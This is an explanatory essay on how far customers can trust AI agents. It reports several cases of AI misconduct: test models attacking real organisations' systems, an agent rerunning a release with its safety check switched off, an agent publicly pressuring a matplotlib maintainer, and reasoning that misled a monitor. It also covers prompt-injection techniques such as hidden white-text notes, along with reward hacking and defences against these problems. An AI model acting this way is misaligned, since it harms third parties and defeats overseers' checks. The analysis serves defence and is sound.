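Someone could also replace the model itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. In a simplified simulation of the summer's attack on Hugging Face, the variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other production models never did. An alignment claim about Opus 4.8 wouldn't apply to the variant, and a customer who checked only the format of the output wouldn't detect the switch.

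Overeagerness is the disputed case. An overeager agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but takes steps the user would not approve. Agents in Anthropic's log deleted branches of code from a shared server after misreading an instruction, and uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. In another example, a safety check blocked a software release, and the agent tried again with the check switched off. Anthropic's article lists such behaviour separately from misalignment.

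By contrast, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), 2026) defines an aligned model as one that reliably acts as intended, which includes "respecting the limits it has been given". An agent that uses a manager's password without permission does not meet this definition, even if its motive is helpful.

The choice of definition affects what a customer can infer. Under the narrow definition, a developer can truthfully report no misaligned models in practice while keeping a log of agents that deleted other people's work. The narrow definition also fits poorly with a case outside the laboratory that Lynch and colleagues cite. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. "Overeager" is too mild a word for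 this coercion, even though the agent may have had no aim beyond getting its code accepted.

### The four incidents

Anthropic's September assessment is the most detailed test of these categories so far. It covers four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computer. Testers told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models.

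- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. It did so in four separate runs. In the one that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
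- An internal research model lost access to its target when the test machine shut down. It then broke into an unrelated organisation's system, but stopped after recognising a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness kept it running, and it went on to enter a third party's system.

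Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August it found the fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

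The shop can't use these figures to predict how often a model would fail on complaints about lamps. Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million, but 98% of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the models had little opportunity to break into anything. The first search found six runs in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, about one in five, in a separate set of tests by UK AISI. These searches and tests also counted different things.

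The incidents were hard to classify, even with full transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described the first three as closer to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly written that the internet it could see was simulated, so its attacks looked like honest mistakes. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that reading because it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic now judged the behaviour misaligned in two ways, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. Claude interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and it kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

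The case against Mythos 5 rests mainly on experiments with its transcript. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers then replayed the moment when it committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. This raised the share of replays in which it noted that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned the original plan only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

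Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise's organisers had arranged access. Adding a notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of replays in which it engaged with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. That looks more like a careless assumption about permission than a determination to continue regardless.

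Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between agents or attempts to conceal the model's actions in any of the incidents. On the narrow definition, the fourth cause was therefore absent, and these were extreme cases of overeagerness. Anthropic still calls them misalignment, so its September assessment uses the word in the broader sense.

The negative findings have limits. The wide search looked first for signs of internet access, so it could have missed harmful behaviour that stayed inside Anthropic's systems. Anthropic also relied heavily on language models to classify the evidence and could not check all their judgements by hand. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation with access to transcripts and staff.

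The UK AISI tests also show that the absence of concealment in seven runs doesn't mean Mythos 5 is honest in general. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

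Alignment training seems to reduce this kind of overeagerness. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that rewarded accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of working around it. It released the other version, which employees found more usable, and now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

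The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also did better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic recreated the incidents in simulation, but the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did better still. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5, 22% for Opus 4.7 and 21% for Opus 4.6. Those rates probably overstate the danger, since an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and any model that concluded the setting was fake was right.

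Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to conduct a cyberattack, but its own tests give some reason for caution. In simulated software and data engineering tasks that the models could not complete within their permitted limits, Mythos 5 tried to get around those limits in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

One experiment is directly relevant to how the shop should set the refund agent's limits. Researchers replayed points near Mythos 5's harmful actions and inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came last in its context, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. An instruction forbidding the refund agent from issuing refunds above the purchase price could similarly lose its influence during a long exchange, but the limit in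 the payment service would not.

### What developers guarantee

A stronger argument does not need the first premise and is based on what developers do. A developer confident in its alignment claims would guarantee its models' output or relax its own checks on the models. Developers do neither, the argument goes, so they must not believe their own claims.

The contracts support the first part. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for judging whether output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it. The customer must also warn its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. Anthropic supplies output "as is", with no warranty that it is accurate or error-free. It accepts no liability for lost profits or other indirect losses, and limits its liability for other losses to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months.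 If the shop paid 3,000 euros a month and its agent sent 100,000 euros to the wrong people, the shop could recover at most 36,000 euros, and only if it had a valid claim.

Anthropic does make one substantial promise about output. If a third party sues a paying customer because the output infringes that party's intellectual property, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay any resulting judgment, subject to some exceptions. The 12-month limit doesn't apply to this promise. So the company accepts some financial liability for its models' output, but not for whether the models behave well.

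OpenAI's services agreement from May 2025 follows much the same pattern. It makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating output, commits OpenAI to defending customers against intellectual property claims, and caps most other liability at 12 months' payments. OpenAI warrants that its services will materially match their documentation but doesn't guarantee accurate content. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, found the same cap and exclusion of indirect losses in the version dated 1 January 2026, and had recorded no change by late October.

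Some terms now mention agents. Anthropic's consumer terms disclaim warranties for "Actions" as well as outputs, according to ConductAtlas. In September 2026 OpenAI added terms that require users of its autonomous agents to set suitable limits and monitor what the agents do. Users are also liable for the transactions the agents make for them.

But a developer could refuse a warranty and still sincerely believe in its model. Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 emails a day and makes a harmful error in one out of 100,000, or about 36.5 errors a year. If each error costs 1,000 euros, a full warranty would cost the developer about 36,500 euros a year, slightly more than the shop pays in fees. The developer would lose money on the contract even though its model handled 99.999% of emails without a harmful error.

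The developer also doesn't control most of what determines the loss. The shop chooses the tools, the database permissions and the refund limit, and strangers write the emails. A warranty on all output would make the developer pay for successful prompt injections, and perhaps for errors in the shop's own records. It would also give the shop less reason to limit refunds, since the developer would bear the loss.

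Another reason the clauses are weak evidence about alignment is that they barely vary with it. Ordinary software companies disclaim warranties too, and OpenAI kept the same liability cap from 2025 to 2026 while releasing new models. If a company would use the same wording for a well-aligned model and a badly aligned one, a customer cannot tell from the wording which one they have.

A narrower promise would be more informative. A developer could repay part of a customer's fees if a specified kind of misaligned action occurred more often than it had predicted from its tests. Capping the repayment would remove the risk of ruinous claims, but the two sides would still have to agree on whether the model, the database or an attacker caused a bad refund. The standard terms of Anthropic and OpenAI contain no such promise, so a shop that drops a check because of an alignment claim currently bears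 nearly all the cost if the claim is wrong.

The second part of the argument concerns developers' own checks, and Anthropic has mostly added to these. After the summer's incidents, it introduced monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes its boundaries, and it extended after-the-fact review of transcripts to nearly all internal work by agents. It also set conditions that outside testers must meet before running unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. Auto mode is a partial exception because it lets Claude Code act with fewer human approvals, though it replaces the person with another check.

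The advice does show that Anthropic is not confident enough to rely on alignment alone, but it has never claimed to be. It describes its approach as layered because it expects any layer to fail sometimes, and it treats Claude's behaviour as one of those layers. If a model attempts a harmful action once in 10,000 tasks and a separate check misses one attempt in 100, then on average one harmful action gets through per million tasks. Without the check, the same model would cause harm 100 times as often. A developer can therefore think highly of its model and still keep the check when a single failure could expose a customer database.

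That multiplication assumes that whatever misleads the model doesn't also mislead the check. Anthropic tested its safeguards on the transcripts of the first three incidents. The cybersecurity filters it uses on released models would have blocked all three. But one of the monitors that review transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning but kept the rest of the record, including the model's actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The shop's payment limit avoids this weakness because it compares the refund with the price on record and doesn't use the agent's explanation.

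## Prompt injection: what better resistance changes

Mythos 5's written reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor without anyone intending it to, whereas in prompt injection an attacker deliberately misleads an agent through text it reads. Developers have made their models much harder to mislead with prompt injection. In a test that Anthropic reported in July 2026, a single attack succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Claude Opus 5, released two months later. Whether the shop can relax any checks as a result depends on why the attacks work and what the percentages measure.

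### Instructions and data in one stream

For each complaint, the harness gives the refund agent's model one text containing the shop's instructions, the customer's email and the order records. The model splits all of it into short units called tokens and repeatedly predicts the next one. The harness can label the email as the customer's words, but the labels are also tokens, and the model learns only from training how much weight to give them.

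Suppose an email about a broken lamp ends with a paragraph that looks like a note from the shop's management, saying that this customer's earlier orders qualify for refunds too. The attacker has set the note in white type on a white background, so an employee would see only the complaint, but the model reads the note too. Even if the model aims only to serve the shop, it may issue the refunds, because carrying out management's wishes is a large part of serving the shop. The shop can't solve this by telling the model to ignore every request that arrives by email, because the model's job includes handling emailed requests like O'Brien's for her 40 euros.

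Attacks of this kind also work on commercial products. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything.

The hidden note resembles SQL injection, but David C warns against treating the two alike in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), where he is a technical director. A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by keeping the command separate from user input, such as a customer's name, but a language model has no such separation. Developers can train a model to favour its instructions, mark which text is data, or scan for attacks, but these measures only lower the chance that an attack succeeds. He is especially wary of filters that block known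 phrases, since attackers can reword an attack endlessly, and of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

He suggests a different comparison, with a problem that the programmer Norm Hardy named "the confused deputy" in 1988. Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. It used its own permission to change a file that the user had no permission to change.

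Programmers can fix a compiler like this by requiring users to hand over their own permission together with the file name. The compiler can then write the debugging output with the user's rights and the statistics with its own. The refund agent is also a deputy, since it can issue refunds and the strangers who write to it cannot. But its model cannot reliably track whose wishes it is carrying out, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

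He therefore advises designers to assume that an attack will sometimes succeed and that a successful attacker can do anything the agent's tools allow. A system that can't tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model. More resistant models make successful attacks rarer but don't reduce the worst harm one could do.

### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of test cases in which an attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts. The rate can rise sharply with more attempts. On an earlier benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 33.6%, and at least one of 100 succeeded in 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

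The success rate of prompt injection also depends on the kind of work the agent is doing, which testers call the surface. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one attempt succeeded rose to 78.6% by the 200th.

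Testers must also decide whether the attacker can adapt its attacks during the test. In the simplest tests, they replay a fixed list of known attacks, but a model can do well on these and still be vulnerable to new ones. Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, a Gray Swan program that refines its attacks by trying them on models. Testers can run the model alone or with safeguards. Anthropic's products use probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Auto mode combines these probes with its check on the agent's actions.

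Finally, successful attacks can be counted by attempt or by scenario. In Anthropic's browser test, professional attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, 3.7% of the attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 11 scenarios (8.5%). A shop needs the first percentage to estimate how many attack emails will work, and the second to estimate how many of its procedures a persistent attacker could break.

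### The results in 2026

Gray Swan built the benchmark used in the July comparison, together with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. It used 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked against several models. The attackers tried to cause irreversible harm, including data theft and unintended payments, so the benchmark is reasonably close to the refund agent's situation.

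| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

A single attack on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, was more likely to succeed than a series of 15 attempts on Opus 5. The other GPT-5.6 models did worse, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 30.4% and 43.9% of the time. This matters to a shop that doesn't want to pay for the most capable model to answer its emails. The test conditions didn't favor Claude, because Gray Swan tested Claude models without extra safeguards, while the public versions of rival models may have included some.

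In September, Anthropic reported results on an enlarged version of the test, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attack success rate against Opus 5 was 0.4% for one attempt and 4.8% within 15, about double the July rates. The set of attacks had changed, and the new setup included Anthropic's standard filters for dangerous requests about cybersecurity and biology, which can pass a request to the older Opus 4.8. A shop that had used the July figure in a risk calculation would have been relying on a number that depended on the test as much as on the model.

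The best model in September, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 0.1% and 1.0%. Most of the successful attacks came through the graphical interface, where 4.1% succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tasks that used other tools. The 0.0% is the most encouraging figure for the shop because the refund agent's work falls in that last group.

In coding, the older version of Shade had succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts on Opus 5. Gray Swan trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts, breaking all 40 scenarios. Probes cut the rate to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 200 attempts in every scenario. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, because the attacker had trained on the test scenarios and real attackers seldom know their target so well. That is a fair reason not to treat 90.93% as a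 forecast, but the test does show that a low success rate for one attacker is weak evidence of how another will do.

The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1, but only on requests that the filters had passed to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, though these may have contained milder attacks, since the filters had let them through. In the older Shade results, the attacker succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 (9.26%) than against Opus 5 (2.68%), almost entirely because the filters sent more of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8. The filters, which guard against a different danger, therefore made prompt injection more likely to succeed.

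Newer models have continued the trend. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant than Opus 5. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, the sort of cheap, fast model that a shop might use to handle complaints.

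According to Cross, OpenAI scored GPT-6 Sol at 97.13% for robustness to attacks hidden in outside content and 99.99% for robustness to direct attacks. If a robustness score is the share of attacks that fail, about one hidden attack in 35 succeeded, compared with one direct attack in 10,000. The attacks in the emails to the refund agent are the hidden kind. These scores can't be compared with Gray Swan's because the tests use different attacks.

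The security vendor PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one known to include successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, other tests have become too easy to reveal that model's weaknesses. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the same difficulty at OpenAI, whose latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests, so the company trained a model to invent new attacks.

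Resistance to injection also doesn't track measured alignment. Anthropic's behavioural audit rated Opus 5 better aligned than Claude Sonnet 5, but in the browser test without safeguards, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded only a quarter as often as attacks on Opus 5. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 5 was the more resistant of the two. Newer models aren't always more resistant either. Browser attacks succeeded against Mythos Preview in 5.9% of attempts, according to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's May system card, and against the later Mythos 5 in 29.7% in July. So the shop can't infer much about its exposure to hidden notes from a claim that a model is the best aligned so far.

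### From fifteen attempts to thousands

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p* and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For Opus 5 in July, *p* was 0.2%, so 15 attempts would give 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%, but Gray Swan measured 2.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The gap is wider for GPT-5.6 Sol, and wider still for Opus 4.5 on the older benchmark, where independent attempts at 4.7% each would give a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, compared with the 63% measured.

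The likely reason is that some situations are easier to attack, so attacks succeed early in some and keep failing in others. Suppose 3% of situations are vulnerable, each attempt on one of these has a 1-in-15 chance of succeeding, and attempts on the other 97% never succeed. One attempt would then succeed 0.2% of the time and 15 attempts 1.9% of the time, very close to the results for Opus 5. By 1,000 attempts the rate would have leveled off at 3%, whereas it would have reached 86% if every attempt had an independent 0.2% chance.

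That would be good news for the shop, but the same measurements fit a much worse case. Suppose each attempt on the other 97% of situations has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success. The success rates after one and 15 attempts would barely change, to 0.21% and 2.1%, but after 10,000 attempts, attackers would have broken 64% of all situations. A test that stops at 15 attempts can't distinguish these two cases, even though the difference matters against an attacker who sends thousands of emails.

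Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts may be better than their first. Anthropic points out that attackers usually don't know how the target works and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The refund agent weakens the first protection because it answers emails, and the attacker can learn something from each reply about what the last email achieved. The shop can strengthen the second by limiting how many complaints one account may send and by investigating refused actions. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several tries to perfect an attack.

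An attacker can reuse an attack that works. The same email could succeed at every shop that uses the same model in a similar way, and it may keep working until the developer or the shop changes something. A 0.2% success rate therefore doesn't mean that attackers must fail 499 times for each success.

Better resistance helps a lot against casual attackers. If the shop receives one attack every ten days and nobody tries twice, lowering the success rate from 3.1% to 0.2% increases the average time between successful attacks from about 11 months to nearly 14 years.

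How well resistance deters attackers who want money depends on the limits on the agent. If a successful email earns one false refund of 40 euros, an attempt is worth 1.24 euros on average at a 3.1% success rate and 8 cents at 0.2%. Setting up a new account and placing a real order would cost more than 8 cents, so the attack would lose money at the lower rate. But if the shop had no refund limit and one success could bring in 100,000 euros, an attempt would be worth 200 euros even at 0.2%.

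### Whether the problem can be solved

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its strong claim on Opus 5's results with auto mode on, when no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. The article notes that this result depends on auto mode, and Anthropic's figures suggest that the safeguards deserve most of the credit. Without them, attackers hijacked Mythos 5 in 71 of the 129 scenarios. With auto mode, that number fell to zero, the same as for Opus 5. Opus 4.8 went from 81 scenarios to one.

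Zero successes in a sample of this size also can't show that the true rate is zero. The attacks may have been out of date, too. In its September tests, Anthropic reused browser attacks on newer models that testers had developed against the older Opus 4.7. If the July attacks had the same origin, the test didn't show what someone could achieve by developing attacks directly against Opus 5 and auto mode together.

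The security expert Bruce Schneier was more cautious a week after the release. He wrote in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". One reader objected that the paper Schneier cited doesn't prove that general prevention is impossible. The reader accepted that it may always be possible to confuse models that take in a single undifferentiated stream of tokens, but thought that other architectures could avoid the problem.

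David C makes a slightly weaker claim than Schneier, that prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is. His argument is about current language models, so it would not apply to a model with a real internal barrier between instructions and data. OpenAI had also conceded that the problem may never be fully solved, as The Decoder notes.

These positions are partly compatible, since a browser agent with two layers of safeguards could be very hard to attack even if no general solution exists. For coding, though, "nearly solved" is difficult to defend after a better-trained attacker raised the attack success rate on an unchanged model from under 3% to over 90%. The browser safeguards may be more resistant, but the July browser test used human attackers with ten attempts per scenario, a much weaker challenge than the new version of Shade.

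### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

The shop doesn't have to wait for an answer, because it can set up the agent so that a successful injection achieves little. David C passes on the rule that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The rule comes from a discussion between Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", and Baibhav Bista.

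Applied strictly, the rule would stop the refund agent from granting refunds, which is its main function. O'Brien may look at her own orders and ask for a refund, but she may not grant herself one, so an agent that has just read her email shouldn't be able to grant it either. It could only prepare the refund for an employee to approve. The shop could soften this by entitling every customer to one small refund without review. The agent would then be using a right that O'Brien already has, and a hidden note in her email couldn't get her anything more.

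CaMeL, a design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich (2025), gives the agent more freedom. It divides the work between two models. One sees only the trusted instructions and writes a short program. For the shop, the program might find the order number and the fault in the email, look up the order, and refund the price if the goods arrived damaged. The other model reads the email and fills in the order number and the fault, but cannot use tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks the shop's rules before every action.

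The hidden note about earlier orders can no longer change the sequence of steps, because the model that reads it can't issue refunds and the model that plans the refunds never receives it. The note could still corrupt a value, for example by making the reading model return the number of another customer's order. The software therefore tracks where values come from, and a rule can require that any order number taken from an email belong to the sender. These protections work even if the reading model follows the note's instructions.

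They don't cover everything. If O'Brien's lamp arrived intact but she writes that it broke, the reading model will correctly report her claim, and the program will issue a refund. An injected paragraph could also distort a summary or a reply without changing any action.

The design also has drawbacks. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the protection, and it typically used nearly three times as much text. Somebody must also write the rules and keep them up to date. And a plan made before anyone has read the email works badly when the email contains an unexpected request. If O'Brien asks the shop to send a replacement to her sister instead of a refund, the program may have no step for it, and adding a step that sends goods to any address in an email would give attackers a new target.

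Simpler designs give up more flexibility. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) call one of these an action selector: the model only picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results. The refund agent might choose between refunding the order, rejecting the complaint and passing it to an employee. A hidden note could at worst make the agent choose the wrong option, but O'Brien would get a standard letter instead of a reply to what she wrote.

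## Checking the output instead of trusting the model

Restricting an agent's actions limits the damage from a wrong answer but doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. The shop can judge that using evidence about the model, such as its test results, training and record on earlier complaints. It can also get evidence about the output by examining the answer, as the engineer did when she multiplied 83 by 97 and got 8,051.

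Evidence about the model gives only a probability that an output is right. If the refund agent got 9,999 of its last 10,000 order numbers right, the next one is probably right too, but looking it up in the order database is better. When an easy check catches every error of some kind, the model's record hardly matters for that kind. A poor record still makes more work, because the shop has to deal with every answer that fails the check.

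### Answers that come with a certificate

Multiplying the engineer's factors together isn't quite a complete check. A program that answered 1 and 8,051 would pass, although its answer is useless. So she also confirmed that 83 and 97 are prime by trying to divide each by 2, 3, 5 and 7. Checking still takes less work than finding the factors, and the difference grows quickly for longer numbers.

For many problems the answer alone gives a checker too little to go on. Suppose a program reports that 97 is the largest number that divides both 8,051 and 8,633. Division confirms that 97 goes into both, 83 times and 89 times, but a larger common divisor might exist. A certifying algorithm deals with this by returning extra information, called a certificate or witness, that proves its answer. In this case the certificate is the pair 14 and 15, because

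14 × 8,633 − 15 × 8,051 = 97.

Any number that divides both 8,633 and 8,051 must also divide the left side of this equation. It therefore divides 97, so it can't be larger than 97.

In *Certifying Algorithms*, Kurt Mehlhorn gives the general rule. For an input *x*, the program returns an answer *y* and a witness *w*. If *y* is wrong, no *w* should pass the check. This rule covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones because it rules out every possible witness for a wrong answer, not just those a non-malicious program would produce.

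Certificates also work for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the shop's manager asks a program whether she can split her staff into two shifts so that nobody works with a colleague they dislike. If the program answers yes, its certificate is the two lists of names. If it answers no, it might name three employees who all dislike one another, since two of them would have to share a shift. Any ring with an odd number of people, each of whom dislikes the next, also proves that no split exists. Mehlhorn notes that a simple change to the standard algorithm produces these certificates.

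Mehlhorn's examples concern ordinary bugs, such as a small optimisation problem that the commercial program Mathematica 4.2 got wrong. He also points out that a program's author can keep the program secret and publish only the checker. Checking output without seeing the program suits language models, since a customer rarely knows how a model was trained and nobody can read its reasoning directly from its billions of parameters.

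### Code that carries its own proof

A similar method works for programs that someone else wrote. In 1996 Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied it to the kernel, the core of an operating system, where a faulty program can bring down the whole machine. A year later George Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, described how any computer, which he calls the host, could accept a program from an untrusted source:

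1. The host publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may read only their own part of memory.
2. The author sends a program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The host's own checker confirms that every step of the proof is valid and that the proof concerns this program.
4. The host runs the program only if the proof passes.

Software companies more often sign their programs cryptographically than supply safety proofs. A signature is evidence about who wrote the program, and a thief who steals the company's signing key can sign anything. A safety proof lets the host check the program itself. If an attacker changes the program on its way to the host, either the proof no longer fits and the host rejects the program, or the changed program still obeys the policy.

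The host still has to rely on its checker, so the checker should be small. Finding a proof may take a large and complicated program, or a language model, but a bug there at worst produces a proof that fails the check. A bug in the checker could let a false proof through. The checker only has to confirm mechanically that each step follows from earlier ones, so its code can be short enough for people to examine thoroughly. Later researchers built such systems from the bare rules of logic and made the part the host must trust about ten times smaller.

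The checker should also be independent of the program's author. A dishonest author could supply a checker that accepts everything, and an honest author who had misread the policy would probably build the same mistake into both the program and the checker. Anthropic's transcript monitor lacked this independence when it accepted Mythos 5's explanation of its own attacks.

A safety proof guarantees only what the policy covers. A program that never reads outside its own memory can still calculate the wrong refund.

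### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics now provides a large test of checking AI output. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 open problems. Only some of the results came with a formal proof, one written so that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians often write these proofs in Lean, a programming language designed for the purpose. Chen (2026) notes in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI cautioned readers that some of the results without a formal proof might be wrong.

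OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised another 14, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Some revisions repaired proofs or corrected the stated results, while others clarified assumptions or replaced an outdated citation.

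Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, a good record for work on unsolved problems, though it includes only errors found within a day. But a mathematician who wants to build on one manuscript can't tell from that rate whether it is faulty. If the manuscript comes with a complete Lean proof of the right statement, she can check the proof in Lean instead of relying on the rate.

Lean's kernel, a small program unrelated to an operating system's kernel, checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. If a step depends on a minus sign that should be a plus, the next line doesn't follow and Lean rejects the proof. Lean applies the same rules whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote the proof. The reader doesn't need to follow the argument, which matters when proofs are very long. A timeline from Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, includes a 1.2-million-line proof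 that people and software produced together.

Lean code does not always amount to a checked proof, however. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises authors to check that their project compiles, that Lean is really checking the proof, and that other people can compile it with the same library versions. Lean also lets authors add their own assumptions or write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, which produces only a warning. The tool Comparator guards against such gaps by comparing the finished proof with a separately written statement of the theorem and a list of permitted assumptions.

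Nor can Lean determine whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose the shop's engineers want to prove that their software never refunds more than the customer paid. They use Lean's natural numbers for whole euros and write the requirement as

price − refund ≥ 0.

Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero. For a refund of 400 euros on a 40-euro lamp, Lean calculates 40 − 400 as 0, and the requirement holds. The engineers would get a valid proof that their software meets a requirement no refund could violate. Writing "refund ≤ price" would fix it, but someone would first have to notice the problem in a requirement that looks right.

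Someone who understands the subject therefore still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, though this is usually much less work than reading the proof. Even a correct proof of the right statement may leave mathematicians with work to do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the papers "the beginning, not the completion".

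### Passing a test without doing the task

Most software comes with tests instead of proofs. A test runs the program on particular inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so a program can pass every test and still fail on every other input. Programmers have long accepted this because mistakes aren't usually designed to get past the tests. But an AI agent working to pass the tests may look for wrong solutions that they don't catch. This is reward hacking, and the program that answers 1 and 8,051 is a simple example.

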